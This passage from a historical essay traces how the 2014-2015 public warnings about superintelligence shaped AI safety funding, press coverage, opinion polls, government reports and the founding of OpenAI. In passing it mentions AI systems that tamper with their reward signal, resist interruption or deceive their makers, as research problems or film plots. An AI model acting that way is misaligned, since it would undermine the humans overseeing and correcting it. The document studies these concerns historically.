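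Bostrom's centre was a joint project with Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a £1 million grant to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER. This is the same award stated in pounds, not a second grant. CSER also had other money. According to MIRI, CSER had received several large grants by July 2015 and could begin hiring.

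### Four years' money at once

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) gives the best count of the field's spending in these years. He included organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, and tried to record money when people spent it rather than when a funder announced it.

| Year | Estimated spending | Where it went |
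|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Growth at MIRI, and a few researchers in companies |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Winners of the 2015 grants, and more researchers in companies |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | New university centres, as fast as they could hire |

The July 2015 grants were worth nearly four times what the field had spent in 2014, but most of them ran for several years. Spread evenly over three years, the grants come to about $2.2 million a year, which alone would have more than doubled the field's 2014 spending.

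Universities often need months to process a grant, so Farquhar assumed that the competition's winners spent nothing in 2015 and 37 percent of their money in 2016. If he was right, the competition can't explain why spending nearly doubled in 2015, but it explains most of the increase in 2016, when the winners would have spent about $2.5 million.

His totals probably exaggerate the growth in actual work. He assumed a company researcher cost $300,000 a year, and several leading researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. He noted that such a move could raise a person's cost about tenfold without a matching change in output. He also left out ordinary computer science on subjects such as verification, proving that a program behaves as specified. A professor's long-running work on verification would therefore have been excluded in 2014 but counted as new safety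 spending once the professor won a grant.

### Why Open Philanthropy joined in

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the competition, and its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why. Open Philanthropy's staff had read the first-round proposals and thought that several good ones would fail for lack of money. Musk had capped his contribution at $6 million and required the institute to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. Any award for a one-year or two-year project would have left part of the later years' money unused, and the extra money avoided this problem. Open Philanthropy also wanted the first competition of its kind to go well, because talented applicants who were turned down might lose interest in the subject.

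Open Philanthropy also hoped to have some say in which proposals were chosen. Dario Amodei, one of its scientific advisers, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. In its later review, Open Philanthropy thought that those proposals would probably have been rejected in the first round without him.

Open Philanthropy was interested in AI risk before the publicity. The organization had grown out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose staff had discussed the subject informally for several years, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). They already knew the main arguments and wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had given those arguments so little attention. They paused this investigation when they heard about the San Juan conference, which they then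 attended. By March 2015 AI risk was one of their priorities.

The open letter played some part in GiveWell's reasoning. GiveWell's staff were unsure whether the signatories had meant to endorse research on machines that escape control. If they had, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they hadn't, then people well placed to examine the danger had signed without thinking hard about it, which GiveWell took as a reason to prepare for the worst. Since GiveWell reached the same conclusion either way, its argument can't have depended much on the signatures. The conference and Bostrom's book, which GiveWell recommended as the most detailed case for one kind of risk, probably mattered more.

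Open Philanthropy raised its commitment in May 2016, when Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority that year and get more senior staff time than any other cause. He judged causes by how important they were, how neglected they were and whether anyone could make progress on them. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance within 20 years of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He also thought there was still far too little work on the risks "despite recent media attention". Musk, the main private donor, was by then concentrating on OpenAI.

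Karnofsky's greatest doubt had been whether any early technical work could be useful, since future AI would be built so differently. He changed his mind partly because he now took a 20-year timescale seriously, and partly because researchers had described problems to him that they could study on existing methods. One was how to stop a system that learns from rewards from tampering with the device that reports them. These reasons came from discussions with specialists and owed little to famous people's warnings. He treated publicity mostly as a hazard. He believed that efforts to publicize the subject had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which could in turn encourage premature or harmful regulation. He therefore agreed with part of the old case for quiet work, and he would soon be the field's most important donor.

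### What the other donors responded to

When he announced the gift, Musk gave his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them. Kumar says the widespread support for the letter moved him to give, though he had been worried about AI well before the conference. The meeting that secured that support was cheap. The Future of Life Institute spent roughly $145,000 on conferences in 2015, about 5 percent of its $2.9 million budget, and Jaan Tallinn alone paid for the San Juan meeting.

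Oxford linked its share of the money to Bostrom's book, noting that Musk and Gates had endorsed it. MIRI expanded its research team from three people to six in 2015, and credited the book and the conference with the rise in interest that made this possible. It had seen that interest growing in 2014 and was already planning to hire.

According to its accounts, MIRI received $1,584,109 in contributions in 2015, about $350,000 (28 percent) more than in 2014. Its summer fundraiser brought in $632,011, the most it had ever raised in one campaign. Grants from the Future of Life Institute supplied $166,943, and an anonymous donor gave $219,000. Together these exceed the whole increase, so everyone else combined gave slightly less than in 2014. The investor Peter Thiel, a long-standing supporter, had stopped giving. MIRI also gained fewer new donors than in 2014, although an online giving event had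 inflated the 2014 number with many small gifts.

Most of the new money came from a few rich people and the institutions that advised them. The anonymous donor may have read about Hawking in the news, but if the headlines had created a large public eager to fund AI safety research, MIRI should have seen more new donors in 2015, after a year of coverage.

The letter may also have influenced government funding. Open Philanthropy understood that a programme director at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for wording similar to the institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also thought the publicity might have contributed to a programme on "explainable" AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but it had no specific evidence of this.

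### What the grants bought

Open Philanthropy reviewed the competition about a year and a half after the projects began. By then the Future of Life Institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grant winners had organised or taken part in. The workshop figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a workshop counted even if a grant winner only attended it.

Daniel Dewey, who by then ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, thought four of the projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have gone ahead without the competition. Open Philanthropy was less impressed by six projects on policy and strategy, and thought some of them would have happened anyway. Eight more grants went to people in the effective altruism movement who were fairly likely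 to have done similar work without them. On these estimates, the competition clearly added something in perhaps a third of the 37 projects, which is respectable for a new field.

The review is not independent. Dewey had helped run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, and Future of Life Institute staff read the review before it was published. He also said he had not studied the projects in depth. He had no obvious reason to be too harsh, so the critical parts of the review are more believable than the rest.

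One criticism was that researchers might describe existing work as AI safety to get the money. Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that mentioned safety but would continue what the researchers were already doing. It named no examples. Relabelling is hard to prove, because good safety research often grows out of older subjects. A $99,750 grant funded work on programs that write other programs from a few examples. Asked for a word that starts with the letter *a*, such a program might return "a", which satisfies the request but is useless. The researchers wanted it to work out what the user meant. Computer scientists had studied this kind of programming without thinking about superintelligence, but Bostrom and Russell were worried about this same problem of machines following instructions too literally.

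Haste also did some damage. Early reviewers preferred cheaper proposals, so the institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why few winners worked on deep learning. Many of the three-year projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. The founder of AI Impacts expected its $49,310 grant, along with $8,700 from Oxford, to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

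The list of winners gives some support to critics who thought superintelligence was distracting people from present harms. About $480,000 went to studies of autonomous weapons, jobs and threats to the financial system, and no title mentions discrimination, policing or surveillance. This gap doesn't show that the grants took money away from those subjects, since Musk gave the $10 million because he was worried about AI risk.

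### A much larger field

By May 2024 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had made more than 240 grants in its programme on AI risk. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide to donors, calls it by far the biggest funder of AI safety. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 184 grants for 2025.

For 2025, there are figures for individual funders but no total comparable to Farquhar's. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million to AI work. If most of Longview's money also went to AI, these two funders together spent around 50 times as much as the whole field had in 2014, excluding Coefficient Giving's spending. One research organisation, FAR.AI, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according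 to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is over four times the total value of the 37 grants made in 2015, though some of the money came from the same funders and it may cover several years.

Little of this money can be traced to Musk's warnings. The largest funder was investigating AI risk before he tweeted about it, and ChatGPT has since given donors a separate reason to worry. The events of 2015 probably made the money arrive sooner. They showed Open Philanthropy that respected academics would apply for grants, and gave its staff a first list of people to fund.

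Donors are again asking how much sudden money the field can use well. In July 2026, *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) modeled a possible "funding shock". It started from another writer's estimate that philanthropists could soon spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across many causes, with only part going to AI safety. These scenarios may never happen, but even one percent of the lower figure would be more than 200 times what the field spent in 2014.

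## The press, public opinion and governments

Professors and grant-makers could read Bostrom's book, but most other people knew the 2014 warnings from headlines. Advocates of quiet work feared that reporters would treat the subject as a joke, that the public would panic, and that politicians would split along party lines or rush into bad laws. Newspaper archives, opinion polls and official reports from the next few years offer evidence on whether these fears came true. The polls are the weakest evidence because pollsters hardly asked about AI before 2014.

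### Thirty years of The New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) measured how The New York Times covered AI from January 1986 to the spring of 2016. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had taken part in the debate he was studying, having led the AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures and helped organise the San Juan conference.

Horvitz and Stanford's Ethan Fast started with more than three million articles and kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any specific hopes or fears they found in it, such as the fear of losing control of powerful AI systems, which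 Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Fast and Horvitz dropped paragraphs that had nothing to do with AI and grouped the rest by article. They then divided each year's count by the number of articles the newspaper published that year, so that growth in the newspaper's output would not look like growing interest in AI.

Coverage fell after 1987, when disappointed investors abandoned the field, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to climb steeply in late 2009, almost five years before Musk's tweets. Fast and Horvitz don't claim to know why, but they mention that shortly before the rise, neural networks had started to work much better and the Times had run a front-page story about Horvitz's panel. An article from that year, probably the same one, reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research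 that might lead to "loss of human control". So the fear had reached the front page through a small meeting of AI researchers, well before any celebrity took it up.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. Both kinds multiplied after 2009, and the publicity did not turn the newspaper's coverage gloomy. But the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period.

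Fast and Horvitz describe this as growth over recent years and don't single out 2014 as a turning point. Their material does show some signs of the famous warnings. They quote a 2015 article about why people like Musk and Hawking worry, and "doomsday" was one of the keywords most closely tied to AI articles between 2010 and 2015, along with "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups". The publicity seems to have added to a trend already under way.

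The data are too thin to show how much it added. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, or seven or eight a year on average, so a few articles about Musk could have changed the trend. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if even one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express that concern. Requiring two workers to agree removed these mistakes but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases. Errors of this size matter little for a thirty-year trend, but they make it hard to compare 2013 with 2015.

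To see whether the trend held outside one newspaper, the researchers trained a program on the workers' ratings and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The fear of losing control became more common there too. The two trends are not fully independent, since people on Reddit often discuss what they have read in the news.

The study is less informative about ridicule, because a columnist who mentioned killer computers to mock them would still have added to the count. So would a reviewer describing the plot of *Ex Machina*, a 2015 film about a robot that deceives its makers. One finding is relevant to the old worry about films, though. The link between AI and science fiction in the Times was strongest in the early 1990s, so the warnings of 2014 can't have created it.

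### From a mild letter to "robot takeover"

The open letter of January 2015 did not use the words "danger" or "risk", and some editors respected its tone. CIO's headline fairly summarised it as saying that the industry wanted to develop smart machines "sensibly", though the article was more alarming. The letter's reputation later changed. A writer for the British site UnHerd recalled it as a warning about the risks of "rogue AI", then turned immediately to Musk's remark about summoning the demon. By then the careful wording had not helped much, because readers associated the letter with Musk's more colourful language.

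The headlines of October 2016 can be compared more closely because several outlets covered the same two official reports within a couple of days. The White House and a committee of the House of Commons both published reports on AI on 12 October, and neither was alarming. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) was dry in both title and text, and quoted the officials' view that superintelligence should barely affect policy. The computer magazine PCMag covered the same report under the headline "White House: We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots" (Mlot, 2016), and its article began with a joke about what films have taught us to expect when a government makes an AI.

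The British headlines were wilder. Griffin's (2016) article for The Independent, *Government is completely unprepared for the coming robot takeover, MPs warn*, covered a report that dealt largely with skills, bias and legal liability. It opens by explaining that the government had no strategy for teaching people the skills they would need once machines had changed their jobs, which is a serious problem but not a takeover. Business Insider's article had a milder headline, *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*, and quoted the committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, who said AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*.

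A few headlines show what editors were willing to print, but not how often they printed it. They suggest that the ridicule took a different form from the one people had feared in 2010, when a LessWrong writer imagined listeners avoiding the subject because its spokesmen seemed absurd. Editors in 2016 instead used killer robots to sell articles about jobs and research budgets, and readers could easily come away thinking that AI risk meant a scene from a film.

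### What Americans told pollsters

The Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, less than three months after the open letter. It asked how worried they were that intelligent machines might one day threaten "the existence of the human race". Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) put the same question to 805 adults in late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. The only figures from before the publicity come from another firm, Cambridge Reports, which asked one of Monmouth's other questions in 1987.

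| Answer | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| AI would do more good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| About equal harm and good | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | – | 72% | 73% |
| Very worried about a threat to human existence | – | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried about it | – | 28% | 30% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments in AI | – | 12% | 35% |

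Survey figures from 2015 show little sign of panic. After a year of warnings from world-famous people, 30 percent of Americans had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", and only 12 percent had heard a lot about recent developments. Most were not too worried or not worried at all about human survival. The 44 percent who were at least somewhat worried may be an overestimate. Interviewers had just asked about armed drones that choose which buildings to attack and machines that make safety decisions at nuclear power plants, which probably made people readier to worry.

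In Monmouth's poll, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. Forty-four percent of those who had heard a lot were worried, against 42 percent of those who had heard a little and 47 percent of those who had heard nothing. If the warnings had frightened people, those who followed AI news should have been more worried. Worry varied much more with education. Fifty-four percent of people who had not gone beyond high school were worried, but only 28 percent of college graduates, who were also more likely to have heard about AI. This is a rough test, because someone could have read a lot about self-driving cars and nothing about Musk. But many people who were afraid of AI in 2015 had evidently not got the fear from recent news.

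The comparison with 1987 is less useful. In 28 years, the share who expected more harm than good rose by only three points. The share who expected more good than harm fell by almost half, mostly because more people expected equal amounts of both. That shift could have happened at any time in between, and the 2014 warnings are only one possible cause.

Between 2015 and 2023, the share of people worried that AI could threaten human existence rose eleven points, to 55 percent, which is probably more than sampling error would produce. Opinions about jobs, quality of life and whether AI would do more harm than good hardly changed. The increase in worry was specific to the danger that Bostrom, Hawking and Musk had stressed, which is consistent with a slow effect of the publicity. But ChatGPT could have produced the same pattern, and 60 percent of the people Monmouth polled in 2023 had heard of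 programs like it.

Worry also rose unevenly across age groups. Based on Monmouth's figures for each group, it rose from 49 to 61 percent among people aged 55 and over, and from 43 to 55 percent among those aged 35 to 54. Among adults under 35 it rose only from 42 to 46 percent, although the share who had heard a lot about AI jumped from 12 to 45 percent. The sample in each age group is small, so any one of these figures could be off by as much as ten points. Still, there is no sign that worry grew fastest among the people whose awareness of AI news grew most.

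Polls from the years in between would help separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, but the available ones asked different questions. Hot Air's *Poll* (2019) reports a survey by the pollster Scott Rasmussen in which 57 percent of voters called AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. That is higher than Monmouth's 44 percent, but it may not mean that opinion had shifted before ChatGPT existed, because Rasmussen surveyed voters, not all adults, and a person can consider something a threat without worrying about it. Fast and Horvitz cite a 2015 poll in which one person in three thought the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. The wording of the question seems to change the result about as much as eight years do.

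### Experts outside their field

The most detailed critique of the celebrities comes from Vassilis Galanos, who studies how technologies acquire their public meaning. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) examines the prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs who warned that AI threatened human existence after the field revived in the years following 2010. Galanos argues that Hawking's standing in physics and Musk's in business gave them authority on AI, although their knowledge of it "remains questionable". He calls such people expanding experts.

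He supports this with a chronology of events from 2014 to 2018 that, in his view, systematically shaped the belief that AI is an existential threat. In a talk the same year, *AI hype and experts*, he also claimed that Bostrom's book relied on "suspicious data in terms of expertise" and that Hawking, Musk and the rest had affected policy. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, he explained the theory behind this, which is that "artificial intelligence" and "existential risk" can mean different things to different people, and the most influential groups help settle which meaning prevails.

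The idea of an expanding expert fits some of the episode very well. Hawking's most quoted warning was an answer to a question about his speech system, and newspapers around the world printed it because he was famous. The idea fits Stuart Russell badly, because he co-wrote the field's standard textbook as well as Hawking's newspaper article, and so was speaking about his own subject. Bostrom's case is harder to classify. He had never built an AI system, but he asked what would happen after people built a much better one, and skill at building today's systems does not make anyone an expert on that either.

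The suspicious data Galanos mentions probably come from Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which leading AI researchers were a small minority. That is a good reason to distrust the survey's dates and percentages, but it does not weaken Bostrom's argument that machines with very different goals would seek the same means, because that argument does not rely on the survey.

A chronology can't settle whether these people changed policy. It can show that officials wrote about superintelligence after Musk did and had his warnings in mind, but not what they would have written if he had kept quiet, especially since DeepMind's Go program had just beaten one of the world's best players. But the official reports of 2016 and 2017 do show how seriously governments took the warnings.

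### The White House report

The Obama administration held four workshops on AI in mid-2016, including one on safety and control. According to the Future of Life Institute, many speakers at the workshop on law and governance wanted officials to focus on short-term concerns instead of AGI. The administration also asked the public for comments and published its conclusions in October as "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence".

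The extracts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) show that officials knew the argument. They described an intelligence explosion and a possible outcome with "humans no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". They noted that "influential industry leaders", which plainly includes Musk, had recently drawn attention to such fears. But they concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy", and they agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts that AI as capable as a person was at least decades away.

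Their main reason, which did not depend on that forecast, was that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, they said, it should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and pay for some research on longer-term problems. If they were right, officials did not need to decide whether Bostrom or his critics had the better argument.

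The most worried researchers had made this position easier to hold. Bostrom's institute sent the White House four research topics that it called "shovel ready", all of which researchers could study on existing systems. They included how to keep a system behaving well when people can rarely check its work, and how to stop one from resisting interruption. An official could therefore give Bostrom much of what he asked for without accepting his claims about superintelligence, just as a researcher could sign the open letter without accepting them.

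The argument fails where the two kinds of danger call for different policies. If the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody could close, a government would want to know which companies were getting near and might want to slow them down. Privacy rules would do neither. The officials did take small steps towards monitoring progress. They proposed regularly asking experts for forecasts, and listed milestones that researchers thought might show general AI was approaching. These included a household robot as capable as a person at the full range of cleaning jobs, a single method that works across many kinds of problem, and a system that can apply what it has learned in one area to another. Large language models had arguably met the last two by the time ChatGPT came out, six years later.

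President Obama expressed the same view in an interview with *Wired*. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but after talking to people like Musk he saw "some prudence" in looking for signs that general intelligence was on the way. He thought that if it came in three to five decades, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". Yudkowsky argued in an essay the following year that there would be no such warning.

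MIRI called the report "very promising", which suggests it had expected little. Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Luke Muehlhauser in 2012 that AI needed a political movement, was less pleased. In the Space Science and Engineering Center's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, he welcomed the administration's interest but complained that the report underestimated AI's impact and so made weak recommendations about transparency.

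The report gives Galanos's claim some support. Besides mentioning industry leaders, officials cited a survey, almost certainly Müller and Bostrom's, in which half the respondents gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. But they called its predictions highly uncertain and used it mainly to argue for repeating such surveys. The warnings had brought superintelligence into a White House report, but officials discussed it calmly and set it aside.

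### Parliament in London and in Strasbourg

The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry in March 2016, after the government had failed to produce even a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), covers AI risk in a few lines of its introduction. The MPs noted a continuing debate about when general AI might arrive, and quoted a warning by "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" that dismissing highly intelligent machines could be "our worst mistake ever". Russell, the only AI researcher among the warning's four writers, is named only in the footnote, which makes the passage a very good example of Galanos's point.

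The rest of the report covers near-term problems, including job losses, biased software, patients' data, driverless cars and autonomous weapons. The MPs thought it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field". They wanted a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, to work out principles and advise the government on any rules that might be needed.

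The commission owed more to quiet lobbying than to Hawking's public warnings. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint submission from the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project. The four groups had suggested a commission like the one Mary Warnock led in the 1980s on the ethics of in vitro fertilisation. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute also gave evidence in person, and the committee cited him repeatedly, mostly on present-day subjects such as medical privacy and transparency. The groups can't claim all the credit, because the innovation charity Nesta had proposed a similar body, but they were influencing MPs by ordinary means and on subjects unrelated to the public warnings.

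The European Parliament came closest to taking a position on AI risk. Its legal affairs committee drafted a resolution warning that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, unless people prepared, this could threaten "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps the survival of the species. Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)* records one member's attempt to soften the passage in October 2016. His version said that AI might pose this challenge "at some future point" and kept the reference to the survival of the species.

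The full European Parliament adopted a much weaker version on 16 February 2017. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) says only that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity", and that passage does not mention control or survival. Elsewhere, members called it essential that people have control over intelligent machines at all times, but did not explain how anyone could guarantee this. They also asked for research into possible long-term risks and opportunities. They focused mostly on more immediate questions, such as who should pay when a robot causes damage and whether Europe needed a register of advanced robots and an agency to advise on them. They asked the European Commission to propose a law on liability, but the resolution itself was not binding.

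The strongest official language about extinction got through a committee's drafting stage but was dropped before the final vote. Members may have found it embarrassing, or simply out of place in a text about insurance and product liability. Either way, politicians were more cautious than the people who had warned them, and showed no sign of panic.

### Indifference more than panic

The subject also did not become partisan in these years. Conservative, Labour and Scottish National Party members sat on the Commons committee that recommended a commission. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official summary, records a vote of 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, more votes in favour than any one political group could supply.

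By January 2023, Americans disagreed by party about AI regulation. When the Monmouth University Polling Institute asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 70 percent of Democrats were in favour, but only 36 percent of Republicans. The two parties have long disagreed about federal agencies of every kind, so it would be a mistake to blame this gap on Musk's "demon" warning. Support for the agency also didn't rise with fear of extinction. Adults under 35 were the least worried about human survival but the most supportive of the agency, with 76 percent in favour.

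The fear of hasty laws did not come true in this period either. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) reassured researchers that the administration was not pushing for broad regulation of AI. Scharping's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (2017) reported that Musk was still calling for more government oversight in July 2017, this time to American state governors. He had first suggested it at MIT almost three years earlier, in the same answer in which he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Politicians had heard his warnings about extinction and done almost nothing, and most did not seriously address the danger until after ChatGPT.

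Indifference best describes the result, but whether it did harm depends on what governments would otherwise have done. Karnofsky worried that publicity would lead to premature regulation, which governments avoided by doing nothing. The AI risk institutes had asked for research money and a commission, not laws, so inaction did not deny them strict rules they had sought. But governments did lose time, because officials who had started to track the leading companies in 2016 would have had six years of practice before ChatGPT.

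Advocates of quiet work had expected ridicule, and in Washington it came mostly from people who opposed regulation. The US Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become conscious, though Bostrom's argument does not depend on that idea. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs" and urged officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms. Such groups would have opposed new rules anyway, but the *Terminator* headlines made the warnings easier to ridicule.

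Scientific societies also complained to the White House about the coverage, but the AAAI asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering too. X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, endorsed the list of accidents in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A Boeing employee went further and wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". So by 2016 a person could raise the danger in a formal submission to the American government, though many of its readers would not be persuaded.

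The Niskanen Center, a think tank, gave another reason for leaving the matter to private companies. It argued that entrepreneurs were already ahead of the government in thinking about advanced AI, and cited OpenAI as evidence. OpenAI had launched less than a year earlier with backing from Musk, who had previously called for the public oversight that the think tank now considered unnecessary.

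## Whether the warnings sped up the race to build advanced AI

The Niskanen Center cited OpenAI as proof that entrepreneurs were thinking ahead, but OpenAI is also the main reason some people believe the warnings did more harm than good. They argue that Bostrom's book and the headlines alarmed Musk and Altman, that alarm about Google's DeepMind then led them to found OpenAI in December 2015, and that OpenAI pushed other developers to move faster. Yudkowsky's harsh verdict on the launch counts against the publicity only if every step is true. If so, the arms race that a few LessWrong writers feared before 2014 began with companies instead of governments.

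Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced an unusually full record of its founders' motives. He sued in February 2024 over its change from a charity into a business. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and meeting notes. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury decided on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

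Musk and Altman testified as business rivals with billions of dollars at stake, and nobody ruled on whose account of OpenAI's founding was true. Their emails from 2015 are better evidence because they wrote them before they fell out. But Altman was courting Musk as a donor at the time, so he had reason to stress what Musk already feared.

### What Altman had read

Altman was interested in AGI before he wrote about its dangers. In a 2014 blog post titled *AI*, he named artificial intelligence as the trend a friend was probably ignoring. He expected AI to fail, as most new technologies do, but thought AGI would be the biggest development in the history of technology if it worked.

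By 25 February 2015, Altman was frightened. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he recommended Bostrom's book as "the best thing I've seen on this topic" and made a similar argument. He compared a machine that wiped people out while pursuing some other goal to a person washing their hands, who kills bacteria without wishing them harm. He also recalled learning, as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted.

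So Altman had read the book and agreed with it before he proposed a laboratory, though it may not have been what first alarmed him. At the end of the second part of his essay, he thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both had doubts about mass publicity. Altman had therefore read the argument in a bestseller and was also discussing it privately with the kind of people who preferred quiet work.

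The second part also suggests how a warning can become a reason to build. Altman noted that people had recently talked a lot about the dangers and very little about remedies. He wanted governments to monitor companies working on superhuman AI and to require safeguards. Ideally, he added, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because the nature of the first such machine seemed very important. Anyone who believes this has a reason to want the good guys to finish first. Since founders usually consider themselves good guys, the belief can give them a reason to build the machine themselves.

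### What Musk had heard from Larry Page

Musk gave the most famous warnings himself, so they can't be what alarmed him. Bostrom's book might have, since Musk recommended it in August 2014, but Musk has always given a different explanation. He told the jury on 28 April 2026 that he had once asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" Musk said he had wanted the opposite of Google, which to him meant an open-source non-profit.

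Musk did not invent this story for the trial, though it suited his lawsuit over the loss of a non-profit. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it "oft-told". In 2017 he had described many conversations with Page to Vanity Fair, whose article pbokelly (2017) excerpted in *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*. According to the article, Musk thought it better to reach superhuman AI first and share it than to let a technological elite keep it hidden, even if that elite included his friends.

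Published accounts disagree on whether the quarrel took place in 2013 or 2015. If it happened in 2013, Musk had his reason for opposing Google before the publicity began. He had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, so he did not need to learn from a book what its founders were trying to build.

Warning the public about AI may still have made it harder for Musk to leave the problem to others. Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that he emailed Altman in November 2015, saying that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He had told an audience at MIT almost the same about the threat thirteen months earlier. But this link between his warnings and the email is a guess about his psychology, and the email would make as much sense if he had never spoken in public.

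### From an email to a rival laboratory

The link between fear of Google and the founding of OpenAI is the best supported of the three. On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world. Musk answered two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

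A month later Altman sent Musk a plan. The laboratory would start with seven to ten people and aim to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A board of five, including Altman, Musk and perhaps Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology in difficult cases. Altman was also preparing a letter on AI regulation, but wanted to hold it until the laboratory was running. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

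These dates make it less likely that OpenAI grew directly out of the San Juan conference, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2023. Almost five months passed between the conference and the first email, and the proposal came from Altman, who apparently was not in San Juan. Musk may have been considering something similar since January, but his first reply doesn't sound as if he had already thought of the idea himself.

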